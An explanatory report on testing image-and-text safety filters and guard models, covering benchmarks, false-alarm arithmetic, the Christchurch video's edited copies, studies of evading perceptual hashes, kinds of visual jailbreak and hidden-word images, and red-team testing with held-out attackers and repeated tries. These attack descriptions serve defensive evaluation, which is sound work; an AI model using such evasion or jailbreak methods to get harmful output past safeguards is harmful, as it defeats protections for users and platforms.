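Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, describe a small guard model from the French company Mistral that answers one yes-or-no question at a time. The developer supplies an instruction about how strict to be, a question such as "Does this content promote violence?", and the picture, the text or both. The model calculates one number for "yes" and another for "no", and the program converts them into a score:

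score = e^yes ÷ (e^yes + e^no)

If the numbers are 1.2 and 0.4, the score is 0.69, which is above the standard threshold of 0.5, so the program flags the content.

SafeVision can give either a bare label or a label with an explanation. Xu and colleagues trained it in five steps:

1. They searched LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images, for likely harmful pictures. They kept a picture only if four vision-language models all agreed that it belonged to its category.
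2. They generated six different questions and answers about each picture. With only one, the model tends to learn the label and lose its ability to describe pictures and follow a policy.
3. They trained the model, examined its mistakes, added missing categories to the policy and filtered the pictures again. They repeated this until the results stopped improving, and gave the new model more weight in the filtering each time.
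4. They trained it further with a loss that counted errors in the verdict more heavily than errors in the explanation.
5. They used DPO on its remaining mistakes, pairing each wrong answer with a correct one.

In the last step, the wrong answers were the model's own, unlike the fixed sentences in the DPO experiment described earlier.

SafeVision was 92% accurate on the researchers' main test set, compared with 83% for GPT-4o. It took 0.3 seconds to classify a picture and explain the result, while GPT-4o took 5 seconds. But that test set came from the same filtering, so it probably contained few pictures on which the four models disagreed, and those are the ones a filter is most likely to get wrong. On UnsafeBench, a test set from other researchers, SafeVision was 71% accurate and GPT-4o 70%. SafeVision's speed is therefore a better reason to choose it over GPT-4o than its accuracy.

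The researchers also tested the models on eight new categories, such as gambling and cults, giving each model a written policy and four text examples. The 8-billion-parameter version of SafeVision did about as well as GPT-4o, but the 2-billion-parameter version tended to revert to the categories it had learned in training.

### Following a policy that changes

*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether guard models change their verdict when the policy changes but the picture stays the same. One policy might allow nudity in a medical setting, while another forbids it everywhere. The benchmark has 265 pictures and 28 policies, and each picture appears with seven or eight policies on average.

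Three AI models recorded facts about each picture, such as whether it showed a real weapon or a medical setting, and a program applied the rules to those facts to produce a label. People who judged a sample without seeing the labels agreed with the labels 88 to 90% of the time, so even a perfect guard model might not score much higher.

The researchers trained their own guard model, PolicyShiftGuard, on pairs of prompts that share a picture but need opposite verdicts. Part of the loss depends on the gap between the two scores for "unsafe":

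loss = max(0, m − (score under the blocking policy − score under the permitting policy))

Suppose the required margin, m, is 1. If the scores are 2.0 and 1.6, the gap is 0.4 and the loss is 0.6. A model that reacts only to the picture gives both prompts the same score, so its loss stays at 1 until it starts to use the policy.

The policy-shift score in the table measures the same ability. A model gets credit for a pair only if it blocks the picture under one policy and passes it under the other.

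| Model | F1 | Policy-shift score | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 0.77 | 72% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.71 | 51% | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.58 | 46% | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.61 | 2% | 0.23 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.20 | 2% | 0.28 |

F1 can be misleading here because a filter that always blocks gets an F1 of 0.67 if half of the correct verdicts are "block". On half of the benchmark, Qwen2.5-VL-3B had an F1 of 0.66 but an accuracy of only 50%, probably because it blocked nearly everything.

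PolicyShiftGuard did much better on policies similar to those it was trained on. On unfamiliar policies, its accuracy was 70%, compared with 78% for Gemini, although PolicyShiftGuard still handled more of the pairs correctly. A developer with unusual rules might therefore prefer a large general model, if users can wait six seconds.

Removing the paired loss lowered F1 substantially, to 0.59. Training the model to reason before giving its verdict also lowered F1, to 0.65.

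### Why a guard model can do worse than its base model

Majumdar and colleagues tested two guard models on ModerationBench, their benchmark of Bluesky posts. On the random posts, Meta's Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 0.14, while its general-purpose base model, Llama 4 Scout, had 0.44.

| Model | Policy | Posts flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | Its own | 11.5% | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.14 |
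| Llama Guard 4 | Bluesky's | 7.5% | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Bluesky's | 6.7% | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| Shieldstral | Bluesky's | 34.2% | 0.07 | 0.96 | 0.13 |
| Mistral's base model | Bluesky's | 9.7% | 0.22 | 0.88 | 0.35 |

With its own policy, Llama Guard caught about 10 of the 24 harmful posts, and Scout caught 20. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few posts (the 95% confidence intervals for the share caught are about 0.24 to 0.61 and 0.64 to 0.93).

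The difference in policies explains some of the gap. Llama Guard was applying Meta's list of hazards, but the annotators had followed Bluesky's rules, which also cover rudeness. Giving Llama Guard Bluesky's policy raised its F1 to 0.24, which closed a third of the gap. Even then, it often passed targeted insults and less explicit nudity that it should have flagged under that policy.

Narrow training probably explains much of the rest. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) examined QwenGuard, a guard model fine-tuned on one set of categories. QwenGuard scored 85 out of 100 on the benchmark that matched its training but 44 on UnsafeBench. It averaged 36 on four general tests, compared with 57 for a similar model without the safety training. It classified a revolver in a museum display as unsafe, although the policy allowed educational displays. It also wrote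 a safety assessment when asked to answer a question about cars with a single letter.

The training method seems to matter more than the data. Piao and colleagues trained a model on the same examples with reinforcement learning, and it scored 72 on the matching benchmark, 62 on UnsafeBench and 57 on the general tests. It lost some accuracy on familiar categories but kept its general ability.

Model size may also affect the results. Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion parameters and Scout has 109 billion, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of safety training.

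Shieldstral, by contrast, which its developers trained to accept new policies, caught 23 of the 24 harmful posts but also flagged about a third of the harmless ones. Calvi and colleagues had reported an average F1 of 0.84 on three public image benchmarks. A developer who relied on that figure would have expected far fewer false positives on Bluesky.

Its training labels also don't account for what the image and text mean together. Like the ModerationBench annotators, Calvi and colleagues labelled a pair unsafe only if the image or the text was unsafe on its own, so the open grave with "Your room is ready, Anna" would have counted as safe.

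### Harm that appears only in combination

For *ShieldVLM*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 2,100 image-text pairs in which the picture and the text are each harmless alone but harmful in combination. In some pairs, the picture changes what a phrase refers to, as when "odd clothing" appears beside traditional dress. In others, it provides a setting that makes ordinary behaviour offensive, such as telling jokes at a funeral. Other pairs rely on metaphor, implied intent or cultural knowledge. For example, bringing chrysanthemums to a wedding is insulting only where people associate the flowers with mourning.

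In a pilot test, existing moderation tools detected these pairs much less accurately than openly harmful ones. The researchers trained their own guard model, ShieldVLM, to analyse how the picture and text relate before giving a verdict, and it outperformed those tools. Song and colleagues found that reasoning made their guard model, PolicyShiftGuard, worse, but its task is different. PolicyShiftGuard mostly has to match visible facts to a rule, whereas ShieldVLM has to infer a meaning that neither the picture nor the text states.

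Several harmless pictures can also combine into a harmful message. *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (2026) tested filters on sets of pictures, with each set joined into one image. OpenAI's moderation model caught 16% of the harmful sets and Llama Guard 4 caught 9%. General models caught far more (59% for GPT-5.4, 64% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 71% for Gemini 3.1 Pro), but they wrongly flagged 9 to 10% of the harmless sets, compared with 3.5% for OpenAI's moderation model.

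A filter that checks each message separately may miss harm that is spread over a long conversation. A user might begin with the history of a weapon, add a picture, and reach a dangerous request only after several innocent-looking questions. Huang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *LLaVAShield*, built a guard model that takes the whole conversation, including pictures, as input and gives separate verdicts on the user and the assistant.

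On 330 test conversations, LLaVAShield scored an F1 of 0.96 for users and 0.92 for assistants. The best general model, GPT-5-mini, scored 0.75 and 0.78, and Llama Guard 4 scored 0.14 and 0.28. OpenAI's moderation model, which accepts only one picture at a time, scored 0.36 for assistants.

These results probably overstate LLaVAShield's accuracy. In both the training and test data, an automated attacker produced the harmful conversations, while the harmless ones came from an existing dataset, so the model could have learned to tell them apart by style. On the test set of VLGuard, a dataset of single requests, LLaVAShield's published precision and recall imply that it wrongly flagged about 193 of 558 harmless requests, or 35%. GPT-5-mini wrongly flagged about 10.

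### Rare harm and false alarms

A filter's precision usually falls after release, because harmful requests are rarer in real use than in a test set. Gemini 3.5 Flash had a recall of 0.67 and a precision of 0.55 on ModerationBench's random posts. If 27 posts in 1,000 are harmful, a filter with these scores catches 18 of them and wrongly flags 15 of the other 973, or about 1.5%. The table shows the results if the filter keeps the same error rates while harm becomes rarer.

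| Harmful posts | Caught | Harmless posts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 in 1,000 | 18 | 15 | 55% |
| 27 in 10,000 | 18 | about 150 | 11% |
| 27 in 100,000 | 18 | about 1,500 | 1% |

The general formula, where the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items that the filter flags, is:

precision = (recall × prevalence) ÷ (recall × prevalence + false-alarm rate × (1 − prevalence))

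To restore 55% precision in the second row, the developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1.5% to 0.15% without losing recall.

Prevalence also changes what a score means. Suppose half of a guard model's training examples were harmful, and a score of 0.5 meant an example was equally likely to be harmful or harmless. If only 2.7% of real posts are harmful, and the posts otherwise resemble the training examples, a post with that score has a 2.7% chance of being harmful. The developer would need a threshold of about 0.97 to flag only posts that are more likely harmful than not.

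Calvi and colleagues repeated harmful examples in Shieldstral's training data to offset the larger number of harmless ones, and then used a threshold of 0.5, which could explain some of its false alarms. OpenAI says its moderation scores reflect the actual probability of a violation, but that may not hold for a product whose users send a different mix of pictures. A developer can check by labelling a random sample of its own traffic at several score levels.

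### Cheap checks first

Platforms reduce the compute needed for checking by putting a lightweight filter in front of a compute-intensive one. *Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system for video at TikTok, which receives hundreds of millions of new videos a day.

The first stage, the router, turns each video into a vector and compares it with a bank of typical high-risk videos. This resembles hash matching, but it detects similar content instead of copies. The router drops 97.5% of videos. In the second stage, a vision-language model receives each remaining video with a question about a particular rule and calculates the probability of "yes". The system uses 1.5% as much compute as running the vision-language model on every video.

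In a live experiment covering 12 kinds of violation, TikTok's software took action on 41% more videos on average, and precision improved by 19%. The vision-language model also needed 2% as much human-labelled data as the older classifier.

The router reduces the compute the second stage needs, and it also makes that stage's task easier by raising the share of harmful videos it receives. TikTok removed about 0.4% of its videos in spring 2026. If that were the true share of harmful videos and the router passed all of them on, 16% of the videos in the second stage would be harmful.

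But the second stage never receives a harmful video that the router drops. If the router keeps 90% of harmful videos and the second stage catches 80% of those, the system catches 72% (0.9 × 0.8). Wang and colleagues acknowledge this risk but give no recall for the router. In their offline tests, the second stage had an F1 of 0.61, compared with 0.37 for an older type of classifier, but they tested only on videos that the router had kept. To measure what the whole system misses, TikTok would have to label a random sample of the dropped videos.

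A developer could similarly check uploads against a hash bank, run a fast classifier on the rest and send only doubtful cases to a guard model. This works less well when the harm appears only in the combination of picture and text. A classifier that sees only the picture would probably give the open grave a low score, so the guard model would never receive it. The fast classifier should therefore take the picture and text together, or the developer should also send a random share of low-scoring requests to the guard model.

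### What a flag should trigger

Whether a flag should block a request depends on how likely the request is to be harmful and how bad each mistake would be. Suppose answering a harmful request is C times as bad as blocking a harmless one. If p is the probability that the request is harmful, blocking is better when:

p > 1 ÷ (1 + C)

If answering a harmful request is nine times as bad as refusing a harmless one, the developer should block any request with more than a 10% probability of being harmful. If it is 99 times as bad, as it might be for help with a mass-casualty weapon, the threshold should be 1%. Developers should therefore set different thresholds for different kinds of harm.

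If a service receives a million requests with pictures a day and 0.27% of them are harmful, the filter in the second row of the table would catch about 1,800 harmful requests and wrongly flag about 15,000 harmless ones. Blocking every flagged request would turn away roughly eight harmless requests for each harmful one. That might be acceptable when filtering for bomb-building instructions, but not when filtering for pictures of wounds.

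Having a person review every flag would be worse in some ways. At one minute each, 16,800 flags would take 280 hours, or a full day's work for 35 people. Each reviewer would see about 50 harmful requests a day, and together they would read the private conversations of about 15,000 people who had done nothing wrong.

When a filter's flag is doubtful, a careful answer is often better than a refusal. The system can add an instruction for the main model to leave out operational details or ask what the user needs, so a harmless user loses little. This works only if the main model reliably follows such instructions, which the developer has to test.

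The developer can set a separate threshold for each response. A medium score leads to a careful answer, a high score blocks the request, and a person reviews the case before the company closes an account or contacts the police. If a picture matches a verified list of child abuse images, the service should block it immediately, whatever the user asks.

### Checking the request or the answer

A developer also has to decide whether to check the request, the draft answer or both, whereas a platform has only the post to check.

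| Situation | Checking the request | Checking the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A wounded man, with "How do I stop the bleeding?" | May block a useful answer because of the picture | Can pass the first-aid advice |
| An innocent-looking request that gets a dangerous answer | Misses it | Can catch it |
| A known abuse image | Can catch it before the model processes it | May miss it if the answer is harmless |
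| A dangerous request that the model refuses | Flags it, although there is no harmful answer to stop | Passes the refusal, but doesn't identify the user |
| "Yes, the one on the left" | Depends on whether the question looks harmful | Misses any harm if it reads only the answer |

The last row shows why a filter on the answer should also receive the picture and the question. The fourth row shows that a check on the request and a check on the answer can disagree and both be right. In Huang and colleagues' test set, users made harmful requests in 170 cases, but assistants gave harmful answers in only 129. Blocking every flagged request is therefore excessive if the developer wants to stop harmful answers, though the developer needs the check on requests to find people who repeatedly make harmful ones.

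It is not clear whether checking requests or checking answers is more accurate. *SingGuard* (2026) used the same collection of conversations and found that weaker guard models scored 15 to 30 points lower on answers than on requests, perhaps because they had mainly learned to recognise harmful requests. In Huang and colleagues' results, GPT-5-mini and Llama Guard 4 both scored higher on answers. The two studies used different models and prompts, so a developer should measure both checks on its own system.

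A filter can check the request while the main model starts its answer, so this check may add little delay. A check on the answer has to wait for the text, and if the service shows words as the model produces them, the user may read something harmful before the filter acts. The service can hold back each paragraph until the filter has checked it, but this slows every answer slightly.

When a model writes out its reasoning, filters can check that too. *GuardTrace-VL* (2025) describes a guard model that examines the question, the reasoning and the answer together, because either the reasoning or the answer can be harmful when the other is not. If users can open the reasoning, a filter that checks only the final answer would miss harmful reasoning that leads to a harmless answer.

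## Testing against deliberate evasion

Most of the filter scores so far were measured on pictures that nobody had altered to get past the filter. People who want to spread a banned video, or to get an answer that a model should refuse, alter their pictures and try again when an attempt fails. A developer's tests need to include both altered pictures and repeated attempts.

### The Christchurch video

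In March 2019, a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack on Facebook Live. Rosen, a Facebook vice president, wrote the following week in *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* that people viewed the video fewer than 200 times during the 17-minute broadcast and that none of them reported it.

The first report arrived 12 minutes after the broadcast ended. Facebook fast-tracked reports about recently ended broadcasts only when the user reported a suicide. This user had chosen another reason, so the report followed a different procedure. Facebook removed the video within minutes of hearing from the New Zealand police, but by then it had about 4,000 views. Somebody had also posted a link to a copy on the message board 8chan before Facebook knew of the video.

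Facebook's software hadn't flagged the video either. Rosen explained that such attacks are rare, so Facebook had too few similar videos to train a classifier on. A more sensitive classifier might have flagged thousands of live-streamed video games, and reviewers busy with those could have missed a real emergency. Some people suggested a delay like the one television stations use. Rosen argued that a delay would not help with millions of live broadcasts a day and would slow down reports from users.

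Once Facebook had the video, it hashed the original so that its software would automatically remove visually similar videos, according to Sonderby's *Update on New Zealand*, an earlier statement by the company. Facebook also banned every copy, even one shared to raise awareness or as part of a news report, so the software did not have to identify anyone's purpose in sharing it. In the first 24 hours, Facebook blocked more than 1.2 million copies at upload and removed about 300,000 others after people had posted them.

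Of the copies it found, Facebook therefore stopped about 80% before anyone could see them. The true share was lower, because that figure leaves out the copies Facebook never found. The 4,000 views were of the original video only, and the company gave no figure for views of the 300,000 copies.

Those copies got through because they no longer looked enough like the original. Facebook eventually found more than 800 visually distinct variants. A core group of people kept uploading versions they had edited to defeat the matching. Many others made matching harder without meaning to. People filmed a television or computer with a phone or recorded their own screen, and websites re-cut the footage to attract visitors. Some of these people wanted to condemn the attack. Facebook had not faced this problem with official propaganda from groups such as ISIS, because news organisations don't rebroadcast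 it and few ordinary users share it.

Facebook responded by matching the soundtrack as well as the picture. It also shared the 800 variants, along with web addresses where people had posted the video, through the database of the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry group whose members exchange hashes.

### Testing more than the original file

A tester who uploaded only the original file would have concluded that Facebook's matching worked. Developers should instead test several variants of each harmful picture, including a crop, a screenshot and a phone photograph of a screen. They should also measure the share of variants caught separately from the share of copies caught. Facebook found roughly 1,900 copies for every variant, and some variants were presumably far more common than others. If ten of the 800 variants had made up 80% of the uploads, a filter that recognised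 only those ten would have caught 80% of the copies but only 1.25% of the variants. Anyone determined to share the video could have uploaded one of the other 790.

Tests also need harmless pictures with the same edits. Many people photograph a screen to ask a model about an error message or a bill, and a filter that has learned to associate photographs of screens with evasion would block these harmless requests.

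Audio matching worked because filming a television changes every frame but keeps the soundtrack. It would not find a copy with the sound removed, and Rosen gives no figure for how many copies it caught. A still picture has no soundtrack to match, but instructions for making a weapon are equally dangerous whichever picture the user sent to get them, which is another reason to check a model's answers as well as the requests.

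Collecting more data would not have solved the problem of rarity, because Facebook could not have gathered thousands of videos of events that had hardly ever happened. A developer can at least measure how well a classifier detects unfamiliar harms by leaving one kind of harm out of its training set and then testing on it. If a classifier trained without footage of shootings misses every shooting in the test, it will probably miss the next unfamiliar harm too. The test should also include harmless lookalikes, such as video game footage.

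### How easily can someone evade a hash?

The Christchurch variants mostly looked different from the original. Researchers have also asked whether changes that a viewer would barely notice can defeat a perceptual hash, and two studies reached opposite conclusions.

In *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks*, Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye (2021) studied proposals to have phones check pictures against a hash bank before encrypting and sending them. Their software searched for a small change to each picture that would push its hash past the cut-off for a match, and it succeeded with more than 99.9% of images. The changes varied so much between attempts that a platform could not stop the attack by adding altered pictures to its bank. A cut-off loose enough to make the attack harder would probably flag more than a billion images a day.

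*Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues, 2024) tested PDQ, Microsoft's PhotoDNA and Apple's NeuralHash, and concluded that all three hashes were fairly robust. It argued that earlier studies had given the attacker unrealistic freedom.

| | Jain and colleagues | Madden and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes tested | PDQ and four other versions or types | PDQ, PhotoDNA, NeuralHash |
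| Hashes the attacker can calculate | As many as needed | About 5,000 per picture |
| Visible change | As small as the search can make it | Below a fixed limit |
| What counts as evasion | The hash passes the system's cut-off | At least 30% of the bits change |
| Highest success rate | Over 99.9% | PDQ 1%, NeuralHash 28%, PhotoDNA 92% |

The last row does not fit the claim of robustness well. PhotoDNA, which more than 70 companies use, failed on 92 of the 100 pictures under one attack, even with the limits in place. It did better only when Madden and colleagues added their own defence.

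PDQ did much better, but two of the assumptions helped it. One was Madden and colleagues' limit of 5,000 calculations. An earlier attack on PDQ succeeded with 73% of pictures after up to 8 million calculations, about 1,600 times as many. The limit is reasonable if the attacker has to send every attempt to a company's server, but Facebook has published PDQ, so anybody can run it on their own computer for as long as they like.

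The definition of success matters even more. Madden and colleagues count an attack on PDQ as successful only if it changes at least 30% of the hash's 256 bits. That is 77 bits, well above the cut-off of 30 described earlier. They chose 30% because most pairs of unrelated pictures differ by at least that much, but somebody evading a filter only needs to exceed the platform's cut-off. A picture whose hash had changed by 40 bits would get past a platform that used a cut-off of 30, yet the study would count it as a failed attack.

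Their defence flips a random 10% of the bits in every hash, which makes it harder for an attacker to tell whether a change has helped. It reduced the highest success rate against PhotoDNA from 92% to 27%. But a platform that used the altered hashes for matching would also miss some ordinary copies. An identical copy of a picture would differ from the stored PDQ hash by about 26 bits, and a light edit could then push the difference past the cut-off of 30. To catch those copies, the platform would have to loosen its cut-off and accept more false matches.

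On balance, Jain and colleagues better describe the risk from a determined attacker, at least for PDQ. A hash bank is still worth having, because most people who repost a picture don't try to disguise it, as the 1.2 million blocked copies of the Christchurch video suggest. A picture altered slightly to change its hash still shows the same thing, so a classifier may catch it. Researchers have also fooled classifiers with small changes, but an attacker would have to defeat the hash bank and the classifier at once.

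### Visual jailbreaks

Someone attacking a vision-language model usually wants an answer that its safety training should prevent. A visual jailbreak is an image, or an image with text, made to get such an answer. Some attackers write the harmful request in the image. Others change the pixels in ways that people hardly notice but that affect the model's answer. Some present the request as symbols or a puzzle, so that the model has to work out what they are asking. Others show an ordinary scene and rely on the model to infer something harmful from it. An attacker can also divide a request between an image and text, or between several messages, so that each part looks innocent.

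Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* that harmful requests conveyed visually succeeded more often than matched requests in text, but only for some models and kinds of attack. For one kind of attack, they also ran a small guard model on the models' answers. It flagged most of the harmful answers and rarely flagged a refusal.

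That result makes sense, since an attacker can disguise a request but still needs a usable answer. The guard model had only 0.6 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so such a check need not take much compute. But attackers who knew about the guard would have a reason to disguise the answer too, and a developer should test for that before relying on the guard.

### Words that people see and models miss

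A model sometimes gives a poor answer because it fails to detect what is in the picture. *When Harmful Content Gets Camouflaged* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tests for this with CamHarmTI, a benchmark of more than 4,500 posts. Each post combines a picture containing a hidden word with text that is harmless without that word. In one post, the people and objects at a family beach gathering form the word "die", which turns a pleasant caption into encouragement of suicide.

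The words are hidden in three ways: objects spell them out, the arrangement of a whole scene forms them, or slightly darker parts of the picture form them. As a control, the researchers showed the models the same words in black on a white background. The table gives the share of words that people and models recognised.

| Where the word appears | People told to look for it | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B after training |
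|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain black text | – | 100% | 100% | – |
| Objects | 97% | 91% | 70% | 98% |
| Arrangement of a scene | 96% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 89% |
| Differences in brightness | 98% | 7% | 5% | 76% |

The control shows that the models could read and knew the words. None of the 12 models recognised more than 2.1% of the words formed by a scene. (The paper's abstract gives 2.1% as GPT-4o's score, but in the detailed results it is LLaVA-1.5-7B's.) All 12 models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

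The contrast with people is less extreme than it looks. Only four people took the recognition test, and they knew that each picture contained a word. Another 114 people, who didn't know this, judged whether posts were harmful and were right about 64 to 89% of the time, depending on the type of picture and whether they used a phone or a computer. Li and colleagues also selected the pictures partly for how well they hid their words from text-recognition software, then checked by hand that people could read them. A benchmark built this way is bound to show a large gap. It proves that such pictures exist, but is little evidence of how often a platform or a model would encounter one.

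Models sometimes called a post harmful without recognising the word. LLaVA-1.5-13B recognised 0.4% of the words formed by a scene, yet judged 39% of the posts containing them harmful. It may have reacted to something else in the post, or guessed. Since the posts are meant to be harmful, a model that called everything harmful would get a perfect score for judgement. A fairer test would add harmless hidden words, such as "love" spelled out in seashells.

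The training results suggest that the problem lies in the image encoder. Li and colleagues trained only the encoder of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using 500 posts of each type. Recognition of words formed by a scene rose from 0.5% to 89%, with little effect on the model's general ability. Training only the early layers of the encoder worked almost as well. Larger language models did no better than smaller ones from the same family, and giving a model three worked examples in the prompt hardly helped.

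This failure differs from the one described earlier, in which models recognised a harmful picture but judged it safe. Teaching a model when to refuse won't help if the model never sees the word. The developer has to improve the image encoder or give the model another view of the picture. Shrinking the picture improved recognition of both difficult types, probably because it removes fine detail and leaves the overall shape, much as stepping back does for a person. A filter could check each upload at two sizes.

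### Keeping some attacks out of training

The Qwen model was trained and tested on the same three types of hidden word, so its score of 89% doesn't show how well it would handle a fourth. Before training, a developer should list the kinds of attack it knows about and set aside some of those kinds for testing only, since new pictures made in a familiar way would test little more than memory.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's safety tests, describes two tests of this kind. The first used a fixed set of prompts that attacker models had written to jailbreak OpenAI's earlier models. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that had produced none of Astra's training data. In the second test, other held-out attackers could read Astra's answers and adjust their approach over several messages. OpenAI reports high refusal rates in the first test and an improvement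 over earlier models in the second.

The fixed set was designed to beat older models, so it is an easier test for a new one. OpenAI makes a related point, warning that the older models' low scores were to be expected. A developer therefore also needs attacks aimed at the new model.

### Comparing each picture with plain text

Every visual attack needs a control in which the same request appears in plain text. Without one, the developer can't tell whether the picture made any difference.

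| Request in plain text | Same request with a picture | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses | Gives harmful help | Safety training hasn't carried over to pictures |
| Gives harmful help | Gives harmful help | Refusals are weak in general |
| Refuses | Misunderstands the picture | The model can't yet read the attack |
| Refuses | Refuses | No weakness found |

The third row is easy to mistake for success. Azulay and colleagues recorded misunderstandings separately from refusals, and warn that some attacks may have failed only because the models couldn't interpret the pictures. Those attacks could start to work as models' vision improves. A developer that counts only harmful answers would not notice this risk until the next model came out.

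Testers should also pair each harmful request with a harmless one that uses the same kind of picture, such as a puzzle whose solution is "birthday cake". If the model refuses the harmless request too, it has learned to refuse puzzles regardless of their content.

### Trying more than once

A model can give different answers to the same request, so one refusal proves little. Suppose an attack has a 5% chance of working on each independent try. The chance that it fails 20 times in a row is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, or 0.36. The chance that it works at least once is therefore 64%. The general formula, for a chance p on each of n tries, is:

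chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^n

| Chance per try | 5 tries | 20 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 99% |
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 10% |

A small number of failed evasion attempts is also weak evidence of safety. If a tester makes 20 attempts and all of them fail, the chance of success per attempt could still be 5%, since 20 straight failures would happen 36% of the time at that rate. To be 95% confident that the chance is below 1%, the tester would need about 300 failures in a row.

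Real tries are seldom fully independent. In one test by Azulay and colleagues, a model gave harmful help with 15% of requests on a single try and with 41% within five tries. The formula predicts 56%. The actual figure was probably lower because the model refuses some requests every time and readily answers others. Developers should therefore repeat each request and count how many get a harmful answer at least once, instead of applying the formula to the average single-try rate. The formula can also underestimate the risk, because an attacker who learns from each refusal may have a better chance on the next try.

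OpenAI uses a strict measure of this kind in its multi-message tests. The model passes a test of n attempts only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all of them.

### Using several judges

When a test produces thousands of answers, another model usually judges whether each one is harmful. The judge's mistakes accumulate over repeated tries, just as the tested model's do. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of safe answers as harmful, a model that never gave a harmful answer would appear to fail on 18% of requests over 20 tries. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card for an update released in August, makes the same point about its jailbreak tests. OpenAI expects the results to vary more with many attempts, because both the model and the grader have to perform correctly on every attempt.

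A majority vote helps here, as it does with human annotators. If three such judges made mistakes independently, the safe model would appear to fail on only 0.6% of requests, though similar models will share some mistakes.

Azulay and colleagues used three models as judges, and all three agreed on 84% of 3,975 answers. Most disagreements involved answers in which one judge thought the model had misunderstood its input. The judges split between refusal and full compliance on only 24 answers (0.6%). This is reassuring, but two of the three judges were also among the six models under test, so they sometimes graded their own answers.

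The researchers settled unresolved splits among the three judges by choosing the lowest score, which makes attacks look less successful. That is a sensible precaution when the goal is to show that an attack works. A developer who wants to show that a model is safe should choose the highest score or have a person review those answers. People should also check a sample of the unanimous verdicts, since all three judges can be wrong.

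### Retesting after each fix

After fixing a weakness, a developer should repeat the attack that worked, along with variants of it. The developer should also rerun older attacks and the matched harmless examples, because further training can undo an earlier fix or make the model refuse too much. OpenAI retests for jailbreaks it found in earlier rounds and also runs new automated attacks.

Once a developer has used a held-out attack to decide what to fix, that attack no longer measures how the model handles unfamiliar attacks. The developer can add it to the set of old attacks, but needs a new held-out attack to replace it.

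### What developers report about image inputs

The companies behind leading models vary widely in how much they publish about how those models handle harmful pictures. OpenAI's August 2026 card gives the most detail. The table shows the share of answers that were not unsafe when a forbidden request combined text with an image.

| Category | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | GPT-5.6 Luna (August) |
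|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 99.2% | 98.6% | 98.4% |
| Extremism | 98.2% | 95.0% | 93.0% |
| Self-harm | 93.8% | 92.3% | 90.9% |
| Erotic content | 100% | 98.6% | 99.4% |

OpenAI found no statistically significant difference between Sol and the older model, and described Luna's fall on extremism as minor and of low significance. But both new models scored lower in all four categories. If Sol were no worse, all four of its scores would fall by chance only about one time in 16, so there may have been a slight decline.

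The extremism test was probably small. A fall from 98.2% to 95.0% would normally be significant if each model had answered at least 250 different requests. OpenAI doesn't give the number of requests, so readers can't tell whether performance held steady or the test was too small to detect a change.

The same card gives text scores for eight categories, including gore and violent wrongdoing, which the image table leaves out. Sol scored lower on extremism in text (90.6%) than with images. OpenAI chose the text requests for their difficulty and didn't match them to the image requests, so the lower text score doesn't mean pictures are safer.

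OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, generally performed better on image inputs than GPT-5.6 Sol, and that a decline in the hate category was not statistically significant. OpenAI doesn't say whether its repeated jailbreak attempts included images.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, also from September, has no separate section on harmful image inputs. It lists four multimodal tests, all under capabilities. The general tests of harmful requests may include some pictures, but the card gives no score for them under a separate heading.

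Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (February 2026) reports the safety of text answers to images only as a change from the previous model. An improvement of one percentage point could therefore mean that unsafe answers fell from 2% to 1%, or from 20% to 19%. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* now lists a card for a newer model, Gemini 4 Argon, dated October.

These reports therefore can't show which company's model is safest with pictures. Even OpenAI's scores cover only part of what a user meets, because its jailbreak tests leave out the filters that surround the model in use. For its image generator, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* describes a separate model that checks the text and pictures going in and the finished picture coming out, and blocks anything that breaks the rules. Developers should test the main model with such filters to see what an attacker would face today, and without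 them to see how much would get through if somebody found a way around them.

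## Testing images whose meaning depends on context

In October 2020, an Instagram user in Brazil posted a pink picture about the signs of breast cancer. It combined eight photographs of breasts with labels such as "ripples" and "wounds". Five of the photographs showed nipples. The name of the disease appeared in Portuguese at the top left. A classifier trained to detect nudity removed the post.

### The breast cancer posts

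This time the fault was in the software, not the rule. Facebook (now Meta) also applied its nudity standard to Instagram, and that standard allowed uncovered nipples in posts that raised awareness of breast cancer. The Oversight Board's *Case Decision 2020-004-IG-UA* found that the software had failed to recognise the words "Breast Cancer" on the picture. The user had written no caption, so those words were the clearest sign of the post's purpose.

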